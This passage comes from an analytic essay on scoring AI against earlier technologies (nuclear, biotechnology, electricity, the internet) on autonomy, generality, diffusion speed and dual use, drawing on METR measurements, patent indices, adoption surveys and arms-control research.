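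Both outcomes have other possible explanations. Better spy satellites made missile limits easier to verify, and relations between the superpowers worsened after 1979. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 US intelligence estimate attributed the clearer distinction to the rockets themselves, and that the anti-satellite talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. These replies make it plausible that a change in the technology was one cause, but they can't show how much it contributed.

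Scoring a technology by phase can date a change too early. Vaynman and Volpe start biotechnology's second phase in 1953, with the discovery of DNA's structure, and score civilian use as high from then on. But they also write that genetic engineering, which took off in 1973, was what mattered for civilian use, and US regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982. A rater using the score for 1960 would therefore record widespread civilian use about two decades too early. Scoring by phase can also hide gradual change. They treat nuclear technology as a single phase from 1945, although the CIA wrote in 1975 that the civilian/military distinction in nuclear resources "is fading".

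### How quickly AI's scores go out of date

Allen and Chan's 2017 scorecard has no entry for autonomy, which is now one of the fastest-changing attributes. The best-known evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026.

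METR considers horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. A model that fails half the time is unfit for many jobs, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that someone can leave it alone for 16 hours. METR's series also starts in 2019, so it doesn't cover the year Allen and Chan wrote.

Estimates of the pace vary too. METR's January figures give a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole series, but 89 days since 2024. The UK government's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the stricter horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time. If these rates continue, a year-old reading is too low by a factor of about 4, 17 or 7, respectively.

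Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now provide much of the evidence for the low end of Allen and Chan's entry for cost, "diverse, but potentially low". On the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points in September 2026, while Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Forecasters need the lag in months, because it determines how long a capability stays with the few organisations able to train a leading model. The gap in points doesn't give that lag, which depends on when a closed model first reached the open model's level.

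The 2017 phrase still applies, mainly because it was too vague to become wrong. A numerical score with a date would have needed revising by now, and the revision would have shown how much had changed.

### Measurements, extrapolations and endpoints

Analysts often put three kinds of score in the same column. A measured score is based on what a technology does now. An extrapolated score extends a trend to a later date. A conjectured endpoint is a score for what the technology might eventually become, often without a trend to support it.

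Extrapolation has a poor record even for nuclear weapons, whose spread informed people first underestimated and then overestimated. Vermeer recounts that some American policymakers at first expected to keep their monopoly indefinitely, but it lasted four years. President Kennedy then predicted that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have the weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them.

Extrapolating the time horizon to AI in 2035 soon produces numbers that nobody could test. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026 and assuming 2,000 working hours a year, a doubling time of 196 days gives tasks of roughly 2,400 working years by the end of 2035. A doubling time of 4.2 months gives almost two million. Both would get the top score for autonomy, but mainly because the extrapolation extends far beyond any task METR can set.

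Endpoints cause a less obvious error when a rater uses them for AI but relies on the historical record for everything else. With destructive ceiling, it is easy to score an older technology by the disasters it has caused instead of those it could cause. These invented scores show the effect:

| Technology | Harm on record | Conjectured endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 | 4 |
| Nuclear technology | 3 | 4 |
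| Biotechnology | 1 | 4 |

If a rater scores all three technologies on their records, AI matches biotechnology and is 2 points from nuclear technology. If the rater uses endpoints for all three, AI matches both. But if the rater compares AI's endpoint with the others' records, AI is 1 point from nuclear technology and 3 from biotechnology. This mixed comparison makes AI look more similar to technologies that have already done great harm and less similar to those whose worst case is still hypothetical. Vermeer notes that catastrophic scenarios for AI are less detailed than those for nuclear war, which is another reason to keep AI's endpoint separate from its measured scores.

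Scoring only the present avoids this bias but can give bad forecasts. In 1964, a forecaster using the current score for rockets would have expected no agreement on missiles, but the superpowers reached one within a decade. In 1967, a forecaster using the current score for space technology would have expected more treaties like the one just signed, but no further limits on weapons in space followed. A forecast made in 2026 for 2035 covers a similar span. Today's autonomy score will probably be too low by then, but scores can also fall, as the one for rockets did.

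### Dating scores and letting them expire

The rater should record the date of the evidence for each score and whether the score is measured, extrapolated or conjectured. For a forecast about 2035, the rater keeps the present score on record and adds a range for 2035, with a reason for each end. The score could stay at today's value or fall below it. A conjectured endpoint belongs in the range only if the rater thinks AI could plausibly reach it by 2035. Older technologies also need dates, and the rater should check whether moving each date by a few years changes the scores. Vaynman and Volpe do this for biotechnology and find that dating its debut to 1917 instead of 1915 changes none of their codes.

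An expiry rule says when a score needs fresh evidence. If a measured quantity doubles every d months, and each level of the codebook starts at k times the previous one, then the quantity crosses a whole level in

d × log₂(k) months.

Suppose each autonomy level covers tasks ten times longer than the one below. At a doubling time of 4.2 months, AI crosses a level in about 14 months. From the middle of a level, on a logarithmic scale, it reaches the next in half that time, so a measurement taken there in March 2026 would be out of date in October. At the 89-day and 196-day doubling times, the measurement would be out of date after about 5 and 11 months, respectively.

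If an attribute has no measured trend, its score can instead expire after a specified event. For capital intensity, that event could be a developer releasing the weights of a model previously available only to its customers. Scores for mature technologies need such events too. For example, nuclear technology's score for capital intensity would have been due for review when centrifuges made enrichment cheaper.

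## Scoring generality

Once a rater has chosen a unit and a date, she can begin on the attributes, starting with generality. Economists have studied it for three decades as part of their work on general-purpose technologies. (They abbreviate the term to GPT, which has nothing to do with the GPT models behind ChatGPT.)

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea of a general-purpose technology in 1995, with three criteria: wide use, continuing improvement, and further inventions in the sectors that use the technology. Electric motors show why the further inventions matter. As Ding and Dafoe (2021) explain in *Engines of Power*, a factory that only replaced its steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The main gains came after machine tools improved and factories gave each machine its own motor.

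The generality score should measure only a technology's range of uses. A technology can improve for decades and work well alongside other inventions while still doing much the same job. Ding and Dafoe count aircraft among such technologies because aircraft propulsion has few applications.

Ding and Dafoe, following the economist Richard Lipsey and his co-authors, divide wide use into the variety of a technology's uses and the range of industries and individuals that use it. A screw has an enormous range of users but only one use, fastening things together. A computer has many users and many uses, including storing information, calculating statistics and playing games.

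Electricity is used in many sectors and has varied uses within a single sector. By the end of the 19th century it powered lighting, communications, transport and machinery, and armed forces went on to use it for radio, searchlights, submarine propulsion and aiming guns. Ding and Dafoe don't rate AI separately on these two parts of generality, but the military uses they expect for it include logistics, intelligence, cyber operations and strategic decisions, which is a lot of variety within one sector.

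### Counting the fields that cite a patent

The usual way to put a number on generality relies on patents. A patent cites the earlier patents it builds on, so the citations a patent receives give a rough record of where other inventors took the idea. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, use this generality index:

G = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ is the share of the patent's citations that come from the first technical field, s₂ is the share from the second, and so on for all n fields. If four fields each supply a quarter of the citations, the squares add up to 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and G is 0.75. If one field supplies 90% and another 10%, the squares add up to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and G is 0.18. A patent with all its citations from one field has a G of 0.

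The formula understates generality for patents with few citations, since three citations can't come from more than three fields. To correct for this, Hall and Trajtenberg multiply G by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of citations. The score of a patent with four citations, each from a different field, then rises from 0.75 to 1, while the score of a patent with 40 citations spread evenly over four fields rises only from 0.75 to 0.77.

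Bias from the way patent offices divide up technology is harder to correct. The US system splits what is essentially one large chemical class into several, while some areas of physics have just one class. Citations spread evenly over four of those chemical classes give a G of 0.75, but if the patent office merged the classes, G would fall to 0. Chemical patents scored as the most general on several versions of the index. Hall and Trajtenberg warn that the US classes bias this result, although they found it somewhat reassuring that the international classification gave a similar result. In Hötte and colleagues' figures for AI patents, switching from broad to narrow fields changes the index more than switching between definitions of AI does.

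Hall and Trajtenberg also tried to find general-purpose technologies without deciding in advance what they were. They started with the 780 most cited of almost three million US patents granted between 1967 and 1999. They kept those in the top fifth for their own generality, the generality of the patents citing them, and the growth of their patent class over the next five years. Of the 20 patents that passed, 18 concerned information and communication technology, including windows-based software and internet commerce. This is a sensible result for the 1980s and 1990s. Despite being strict, the filter also passed two odd cases, a patent on absorbable surgical stitches and one on a process for making paper and treating sewage.

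Electricity is a tougher test, because it should score highly on any good measure of generality. In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas applied similar measures to patents that publicly traded companies held in the 1920s, and rejected the hypothesis that electricity was a general-purpose technology. This more likely reflects a gap in the measures than a lack of uses for electricity. Patent citations show which later inventions drew on an idea, so they miss uses that don't lead to a patent, such as a bakery installing electric lights.

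### Counting the tasks a technology could speed up

Occupational exposure measures are based on work instead of inventions. Researchers take a list of the tasks in each occupation and estimate how many a technology could speed up.

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of this kind, describes the AI of early 2023. Human raters and GPT-4 classified the tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. They counted a task as directly exposed if a large language model could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. A second category covered tasks that would need extra software built around the model, and one of the study's measures gives these half weight. On that measure, an occupation with 20 tasks, of which 4 are directly exposed and 8 need extra software, has an exposure of (4 + ½ × 8)/20, or 40%.

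On this basis, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% in occupations with at least half exposed. The model alone could substantially speed up about 15% of all tasks, and extra software raised that share to between 47% and 56%. Most of the estimated breadth therefore depended on software that developers would have to build around the models. The raters also judged what AI could do without observing anyone using it.

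Later studies count the tasks people actually use AI for. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, matched over four million conversations with its Claude models to O*NET tasks. In about 36% of occupations, they found AI use for at least a quarter of the tasks. Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 put this share at 49%, after pooling the data from all its reports so far. Pooling raises the figure because a task stays in the count once it has appeared. The data also exclude the use of other companies' models, and a user who brings Claude a legal task may not be a lawyer.

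Software development and writing accounted for nearly half of the use in the 2025 study. This concentration is a reason for caution, but the use of electricity was also concentrated at first, mainly in street lighting and street railways. A rater should score generality by the range of purposes AI serves and count the amount of use for each purpose under diffusion speed.

### Tests of whether AI is a general-purpose technology

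Many writers apply the label to AI without testing whether it fits, as Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) does in *AI and the Economy*. Hötte and colleagues tested it on their four sets of patents. They measured growth in AI patents and in the patents citing them, the spread of those citations across fields, and the variety of other fields in which patent offices classify AI inventions. All four sets qualified, the keyword and WIPO sets most clearly.

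Job advertisements offer a separate check, since they show which technologies employers want to use. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, compared 21 emerging technologies, including blockchain, 3D printing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Their data came from more than 40,000 online job boards and covered 2010 to 2019. They ranked each technology on four measures:

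- how evenly the advertisements mentioning it are spread across industries
- how many of those advertisements are for research jobs
- what fraction of them are for research jobs
- how evenly the research jobs are spread across industries

Among the 21 technologies scored, machine learning and related technologies, such as data science and natural language processing, consistently ranked at or near the top. Most of the others did not look like general-purpose technologies in their current form. The measures correlated strongly with patent-based ones and helped predict how those would change, which suggests that they capture something real. But they give only relative ranks, so ranking above blockchain doesn't show that AI is as general as electricity, which was not among the 21.

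Both datasets end in 2019, when AI consisted mostly of specialised systems. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that pre-trained models, which learn from huge general collections of data before they are given a particular task, have since turned AI into a general-purpose technology. Previously, a hospital that wanted to predict pneumonia trained a model on its own cases, and that model might not work at a nearby hospital. Now one model can write code, summarise legal documents and hold a conversation. This affects the choice of unit, because in 2015 only the field as a whole could have scored high on generality, but today a single frontier model can too.

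Leusin and colleagues doubt that the general-purpose framework suits AI, partly because people can embed AI in so many other technologies that its spread is particularly hard to measure. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but it also implies that AI has a very wide range of uses.

### Field's objection to the lists

The economic historian Alexander Field questioned the whole concept of general purpose technologies in *Does Economic History Need GPTs?* (2008), objecting that economic historians disagree about which technologies belong on the list. More recent lists also differ. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes the factory system and chemical engineering among its examples. Zeytoon-Nejad's examples include neither, but add the internal combustion engine. Lipsey and his co-authors start thousands of years earlier, with the domestication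 of plants. Ding and Dafoe point out that some scholars count aircraft, although none of the lists Field surveyed did.

A forecaster who wants to use "general-purpose technologies" as a reference class has a serious problem, because her base rate for almost any outcome will depend on whether she includes only steam, electricity and computing or also earlier technologies, going back to the first crops.

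A graded score avoids part of the problem. Ding and Dafoe accept that generality falls on a spectrum with a fuzzy boundary, and a scale from 0 to 4 can reflect that. If one rater gives the internal combustion engine a 3 and another gives it a 4, its distance from AI changes by one point, but the engine stays in the comparison. Grading doesn't resolve disagreements about what is being scored. Some people see the factory system as a technology and others as a way of organising work, so their scores will differ.

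### Why generality says little about catastrophe

Wide use doesn't imply great destructiveness, as the earlier example of electricity shows. The internet is another example, and it is as general as AI. Nuclear technology has few uses but a destructive ceiling of 4. The worst thing a technology can do depends on its most dangerous use, so adding harmless uses doesn't change it. A high generality score is therefore weak evidence for or against a technology's potential to cause catastrophe.

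Generality affects how a technology contributes to war. Britain had 154 aeroplanes in August 1914, but its factories were making 30,000 a year by the end of the war. Ding and Dafoe attribute this increase to cheap and plentiful electricity. AI could similarly add to military power by making industry more productive. That would affect the balance of power between states, but whether an AI system could itself cause mass deaths is a separate question.

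The economic effects of even a very general technology can vary. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) compared the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. It found no general boost to productivity, and the gains varied widely. Ding and Dafoe reply that later research, which measured adoption by patenting instead of electricity use, does suggest a general boost. The dispute is still a reason not to base a growth forecast directly on a generality score of 4.

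### Inventions that help people invent

Some economists think AI could change how research is done, which might justify a score above 4. In the usual account of a general-purpose technology, its makers improve it, users in other industries invent new applications, and those applications encourage further improvements. An AI system that does research could contribute to every step and, unlike electricity, could find new uses for itself.

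A technology can help people invent without having many uses. In 1957, the economist Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn as the invention of a method of inventing, because it gave breeders a way to develop better corn for each locality. Hybrid corn was useful only to people who grew or bred corn, so it would score near 0 for generality.

Adding a score of 5 for AI alone wouldn't change its nearest neighbour either, because its distance from every older technology would grow by one point. A forecaster who thinks AI research will determine how fast AI improves should score that effect as a separate attribute, on which the older technologies can also differ, and keep 4 as the top score for generality.

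### Anchors and scores

A technology scores 0 for generality if it does one job for one industry or profession, as the atomic bomb did in 1945. It scores 4 if most industries use it for many unrelated jobs. The rater gives separate marks from 0 to 4 for variety of uses and range of users, then averages them and rounds halves down. The marks below are judgements about each technology as of 2026.

| Technology | Variety of uses | Range of users | Generality |
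|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Internet | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Nuclear technology | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Biotechnology | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Cryptography | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Industrial chemistry | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| AI, low scoring | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AI, high scoring | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Cryptography resembles the screw in that almost every industry uses it for a few related jobs, such as keeping data secret and proving identity. A rater who took the lower of the two marks instead of the average would give cryptography a 1. Industrial chemistry supplies almost everyone, but mostly with materials.

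Biotechnology is the hardest to score. It mainly serves medicine, farming and some manufacturing, which supports a 2. But Maryann Feldman and Ji Woong Yoon found that an early technique for recombining DNA had the characteristics of a general-purpose technology, so a 3 is also defensible.

AI gets a 4 in both scorings, even though it does less for manual work than for office work. The range of users depends on how many industries can use AI, and a building firm can still use it for contracts, schedules and accounts. On this attribute, AI therefore matches electricity and the internet, and differs by 1 point from industrial chemistry, 2 from biotechnology and cryptography, and 3 from nuclear technology.

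## Scoring diffusion speed

Writers disagree about how fast AI will spread. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) names diffusion speed as the key difference between AI and nuclear technology, because AI has far lower barriers to entry. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. Both can cite accurate figures, because "how fast" doesn't specify when to start measuring or what counts as the end point.

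### Starting the clock

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, surveyed more than 10,000 working-age Americans about their use of generative AI. They copied the wording of questions that a US government survey had asked about computers since 1984, to compare the two technologies. They measure adoption from each technology's first mass-market product, which they date to 1981 for the personal computer (the IBM PC), 1995 for the internet (its opening to commercial traffic) and 2022 for generative AI (ChatGPT). They based these dates partly on ChatGPT's answers.

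Other dates for the personal computer are defensible. Three popular models went on sale in 1977, and *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) dates its invention to 1973. The table shows how long each technology took to reach a quarter of American workers.

| Start of the clock | Personal computer | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invention (1973) or start of the research field (1950s) | 11 years | About 70 years |
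| First popular products (1977 and 2022) | 7 years | 2 years |
| IBM PC (1981) and ChatGPT (2022) | 3 years | 2 years |

The surveys began in 1984 and 2024, so either technology may have reached a quarter of workers before then. The top row compares a whole research field with one kind of machine, which makes AI look very slow. If we count from the first electronic computers of the 1940s, the personal computer took about 40 years.

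Measuring from ChatGPT's launch has the opposite problem, because diffusion will always look fast if it is measured from the latest generation of a technology. In Fink and colleagues' data, mobile phones reached the average country 14 years after their invention in 1973, while 4G networks took 2 years from their launch in 2009. A rater who measures AI's diffusion from 2022 should explain why ChatGPT was more like the first mobile phone than like 4G.

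### Stopping the clock

The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* has higher figures than the working paper. All of these figures describe the United States in late 2024.

| Measure of use | Level |
|---|---|
| Any use, at work or elsewhere | 45% of adults aged 18–64 |
| Use for work in the previous week | 27% of workers |
| Use for work every workday | 10% of workers |
| Work done with AI's help | 1–7% of work hours |
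| Time saved, by workers' own estimates | 1.4% of work hours |

AI took about two years to reach 20% on the first two measures and had not yet reached it on the other three. Someone who uses a chatbot for half an hour on two days of a 40-hour week counts as a full user in the second row, but AI has helped with only 2.5% of her hours. Narayanan makes the same contrast with lower figures, 40% of adults and 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

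Early data on first use also reveal little about where adoption will end. Researchers usually describe first use with an S-shaped curve, which Griliches fitted to the spread of hybrid corn in 1957:

share of users at time t = L / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here L is the share that eventually adopts the technology, b is the speed, and a sets the date. In the early years the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the share is close to L × e^(a + bt). Doubling L then has the same effect as starting a little earlier, so a forecaster can't tell from early data whether a technology will reach everyone or stop at half. The curve also describes only how many people use a technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies no longer follow it once the data include how intensively people use them.

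### How long technologies took to reach other countries

The longest records of diffusion speed are comparisons across countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Comin and Hobijn inferred each adoption date from the shape of a country's usage curve. Use grows steeply soon after a technology arrives and more slowly later, so a steep curve suggests a recent arrival. Their earlier draft (Comin and Hobijn 2008) gives the example of steam and motor ships. The American curve fits adoption in 1813, 25 years after the first US steamboat patent, while the Nigerian curve fits adoption in 1959.

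*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separately measures when a technology arrives in a country and how intensively it is used there. Across 25 technologies and 139 countries, the average lag between invention and arrival was 42 years. Over two centuries, the lags of poor countries fell towards those of rich ones, but the gap in intensity of use grew. A poor country may therefore now get a new technology soon after a rich one does and still use it much less.

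Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The last column below shows each technology's intensity of use in developing economies relative to advanced ones.

| Technology | Start year | Average lag in years | Relative intensity of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Fertiliser | 1910 | 48 | 95% |
| Synthetic fibre | 1924 | 37 | 61% |
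| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

The internet reached countries about eight times faster than electricity did, but the gap in intensity of use is about the same for both. 4G looks like an exception, and Fink and colleagues conclude from 4G and earlier mobile networks that the gap is closing for recent technologies. However, their mobile data count everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it, which is closer to measuring arrival than intensity.

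These lag estimates are rough. Fink and colleagues got plausible and precise estimates for only 57% of their country-technology pairs, and they count an estimate as plausible even if it dates adoption up to ten years before invention. Some of the internet estimates date adoption nine years before invention, a large error for a technology with an average lag of six years.

In the 2008 draft, technologies invented ten years later had a lag between invention and first use that was 4.3 years shorter on average, and the lag shrank at almost the same rate before and after 1950. We should therefore expect the newest major technology to be the fastest so far. If AI sets a record for first use, that would continue a two-century trend, so it would be weak evidence that AI is unlike earlier technologies.

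### Electricity in American factories and homes

Commercial power stations opened in the United States in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half of the mechanical power in American factories until around 1920. A steam-powered factory had one central engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Giving each machine its own motor brought large gains only if the owner rearranged the factory, and few owners had reason to do that while their steam engines still worked.

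Homes didn't need reorganising in this way, but most had to wait for a power line. About a third of American homes had electricity in 1920 and about two thirds in 1930. Electricity was therefore slow by both measures, time to first use and time to deep use.

Differences between countries lasted for decades too. Ding and Dafoe calculate that Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain did in 1910.

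### AI's latest figures

Personal computers and the internet spread faster. In Bick and colleagues' comparison, 20% of American adults used a computer three years after the IBM PC's release, and 70% did after 22 years. The internet reached 20% in its second year and 60% in its seventh.

AI is ahead of both on first use. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI by August 2025. *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) puts the figure at 62% for May 2026. AI therefore took about three and a half years to reach the level the internet reached in seven. Worldwide, OpenAI reported more than 300 million weekly ChatGPT users in December 2024 and 900 million, or about one person in nine, in February 2026.

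The figures for regular use at work are less dramatic. SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* reports that the share of Americans using generative AI outside work rose from 36.0% to 48.7% between August 2024 and August 2025, while the share using it for work rose only from 33.3% to 37.4%. About a quarter of users in the Stanford figures, or roughly 15% of adults, use it daily. Of the three surveys of work use that the Stanford lab tracks, two show it rising towards 50% in 2026 and the third shows a fall.

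Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did with AI's help. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but the share exceeded 70% in only one occupation in six and for no single task. AI use varies even among people doing nearly the same work.

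Shallow use may be an early stage. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, which suggests that people learn it for one purpose and then try it on others. But in the Stanford lab's sources, executives in seven countries predicted between May and July 2026 that AI use would grow only modestly over the next three years. In most of those countries, they expected fewer firms to use generative AI.

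Official counts of firms show lower rates of AI use than counts of workers. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7% of firms used AI in December 2023 and 5.4% in February 2024, when it asked only about use in producing goods or services. After it broadened the question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. A rater who joined the two series would mistake some of the effect of the new wording for diffusion. Counts of firms also give a bakery the same weight as a bank with 50,000 staff, and managers may not know that their employees use a chatbot.

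The evidence is still preliminary if diffusion speed is scored by the time a technology takes to produce a measured productivity gain. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that industries with more AI use have had faster productivity growth in both Europe and the United States. They do not claim that AI caused the faster growth, and industries that were already growing quickly may have been more ready to try AI.

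### Does AI get credit for earlier technologies?

AI spread quickly partly because people had already paid for the devices and networks it needed. In 2022, 96.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access. A family that wanted a computer in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. On this view, AI's steep adoption curve partly reflects the earlier spread of phones and broadband.

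Bick and colleagues' working paper supports the cost explanation. At work, where employers usually buy the equipment, 27% of people used AI after two years and 25% used computers after three. Outside work, where people had to buy their own computers, the figures were 34% for AI and 5% for computers. Cost probably isn't the whole explanation, since the published version finds that AI spread faster than the computer at work too.

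A rater should still count this advantage towards AI's score for first use, because easy distribution is a real property of AI. If she wants to predict how many people will be able to use a new model next year, it makes no difference who paid for their phones. Earlier technologies had similar help. Many early internet users connected over telephone lines, so a rater who subtracted the advantage from AI's score would have to correct the internet's score as well.

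The advantage of running on existing networks should count for much less towards deep use. A hospital can open a chatbot today, but before AI can plan its operating theatres, the hospital needs usable records, trained staff and someone who is responsible for mistakes, and the networks don't supply these. The advantage is also smaller in developing economies, which use the internet less than half as intensively as advanced ones.

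### Anchors and scores

The score depends on how long it takes, after the first commercial product, for most of the people or organisations that could use the technology to use it regularly. A technology scores 4 if this takes up to 5 years, 3 for up to 15, 2 for up to 30, 1 for up to 60 and 0 for longer. If regular use levels off among a minority of possible users, the technology scores at most 1.

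| Technology | Diffusion speed |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 1 |
| Internet | 3 |
| Nuclear technology | 1 |
| Biotechnology | 2 |
| Cryptography | 2 |
| Industrial chemistry | 2 |
| AI, low scoring (deep use in organisations) | 2 |
| AI, high scoring (first use) | 4 |

Fink and colleagues' data don't cover nuclear technology, biotechnology or cryptography, so their scores are rougher. Nuclear technology gets a 1 because most countries have neither reactors nor weapons, although their absence reflects government restrictions as well as technical difficulty. Biotechnology reached routine use in medicine and farming roughly two decades after the first genetically engineered drug. Encryption for websites appeared in the mid-1990s and protected about half of page visits some 20 years later.

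Industrial chemistry gets a borderline 2. The lag for fertiliser is almost as long as electricity's, which would justify a 1, but synthetic fibres spread sooner, and developing economies, once they had fertiliser, used it almost as intensively as advanced ones.

AI's score of 4 is based on measured use, since more than half of working-age Americans had used generative AI within three years of ChatGPT's release. The score of 2 is an extrapolation, because AI has not yet reached deep use in most organisations. It is based on the assumption that reaching deep use will take roughly as long as the personal computer took to reach 70% of Americans. Citing the 2 as evidence that AI will diffuse slowly would therefore be circular.

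A rater should use the same clock for AI and the older technologies. Electricity scores 1 on both clocks. The internet scores 3 for first use, but Narayanan argues that its effects on office work took a few decades to unfold, which would make it a 2 for deep use. On this attribute, AI is then 1 point from the internet and 3 from electricity for first use. For deep use, it is level with the internet and 1 point from electricity.

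## Scoring dual use against chemistry, biotechnology and cryptography

If AI spreads fast, a government that wants to restrict its harmful uses will have to tell them apart from the harmless ones. Asking whether a technology is dual use doesn't help much, because the answer is nearly always yes. Vermeer answered yes for three of his four technologies, and Vaynman and Volpe found that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian value. A yes/no score puts armoured vehicles in the same category as uranium enrichment, even though anyone can tell a tank from a bank's armoured van, while inspectors need access and instruments to find out what an enrichment plant is for.

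### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe replace the yes/no answer with two ratings, each high or low. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Raters judge it from four features.

| Feature | Low distinguishability | High distinguishability |
|---|---|---|
| Physical properties | Small or identical | Large or different |
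| Development process | Overlapping | Divergent |
| Deployment | Similar | Distinct |
| Conversion to military use | Fast | Slow |

Metal warships rate high because they have large guns and heavy armour, and shipyards build them differently from cargo ships. A navy could disguise one as a merchant vessel only by making it worse at fighting.

*Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Raters judge it by pervasiveness (the range and variety of uses) and marginal cost (the cost of developing and deploying each unit). Low marginal cost counts towards high integration because cheap technologies tend to spread.

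The codebook has no formula for combining these features. For each phase of a technology's history, the rater describes every feature, decides which ones mattered most in that case, notes any that support the opposite rating, and chooses high or low. For integration, the rater does this separately for military and civilian use and records a mixed result if the two ratings differ. Two raters could therefore agree about every feature of a technology and still rate it differently.

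Both ratings affect how hard it is to check compliance with a treaty. Suppose states agree to ban armed drones. Distinguishability is low because armed and civilian drones look alike, so inspectors would have to visit civilian factories. Integration is high, which makes these intrusive inspections risky to accept, because inspectors could also learn trade secrets or find weak points in military drones that the treaty allows.

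### The dead zone

The two ratings give four combinations. The numbers show how many of Vaynman and Volpe's 29 episodes fall into each.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Low integration | Best prospects for arms control (2) | Agreements possible with intrusive inspections (6) |
| High integration | Agreements possible with limited inspections or none (16) | "Dead zone" (5) |

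In the dead zone, a treaty needs inspections that states won't accept. The zone contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Only biotechnology became subject to an arms control treaty while in the zone, and that treaty has no inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately, and five are neutral. The result is impressive, but they rated the episodes themselves, and some of the ratings are generous. They count the absence of a treaty on motor vehicles as strong support, although states had little reason to want one. Yet they count the absence of a treaty on hypersonic vehicles as neutral because other factors made arms control unattractive.

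Their dataset covers four technologies that forecasters often compare with AI.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Military integration | Civilian integration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Low | Low | High | Ban with intrusive inspections |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | Low | Low | High | Ban without inspections |
| Cyber weapons | Low | High | High | No arms control agreement |
| Nuclear | Low | Low | Low | Limits on spread, with intrusive inspections |

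Distinguishability is low for all four, so this rating alone can't show which one AI resembles most. Chemical technology and biotechnology have identical ratings on every dimension but different outcomes. Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference by whose concerns mattered more in the negotiations. They place chemical weapons outside the dead zone because industry's objections proved manageable, and biotechnology inside it because industry's objections were severe. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on knowing how the negotiations went, so a forecaster with only the ratings could not have predicted which technology would get inspections.

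### Chemistry has lists that AI lacks

Sarin, a nerve agent, and ethylene glycol, a common industrial chemical, are both colourless, odourless liquids. Many chemical plants can make a wide range of products, and an observer outside the plant may not know which ones it is making. Even so, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and has one of the most intrusive inspection systems of any arms control treaty.

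The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers warfare agents and their closest precursors, which have few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with legitimate uses in small quantities, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene. States must declare their weapons stockpiles and the facilities that produced them. Inspectors check that civilian industry isn't making weapons. During an inspection, the host may lock away data and cover sensitive equipment.

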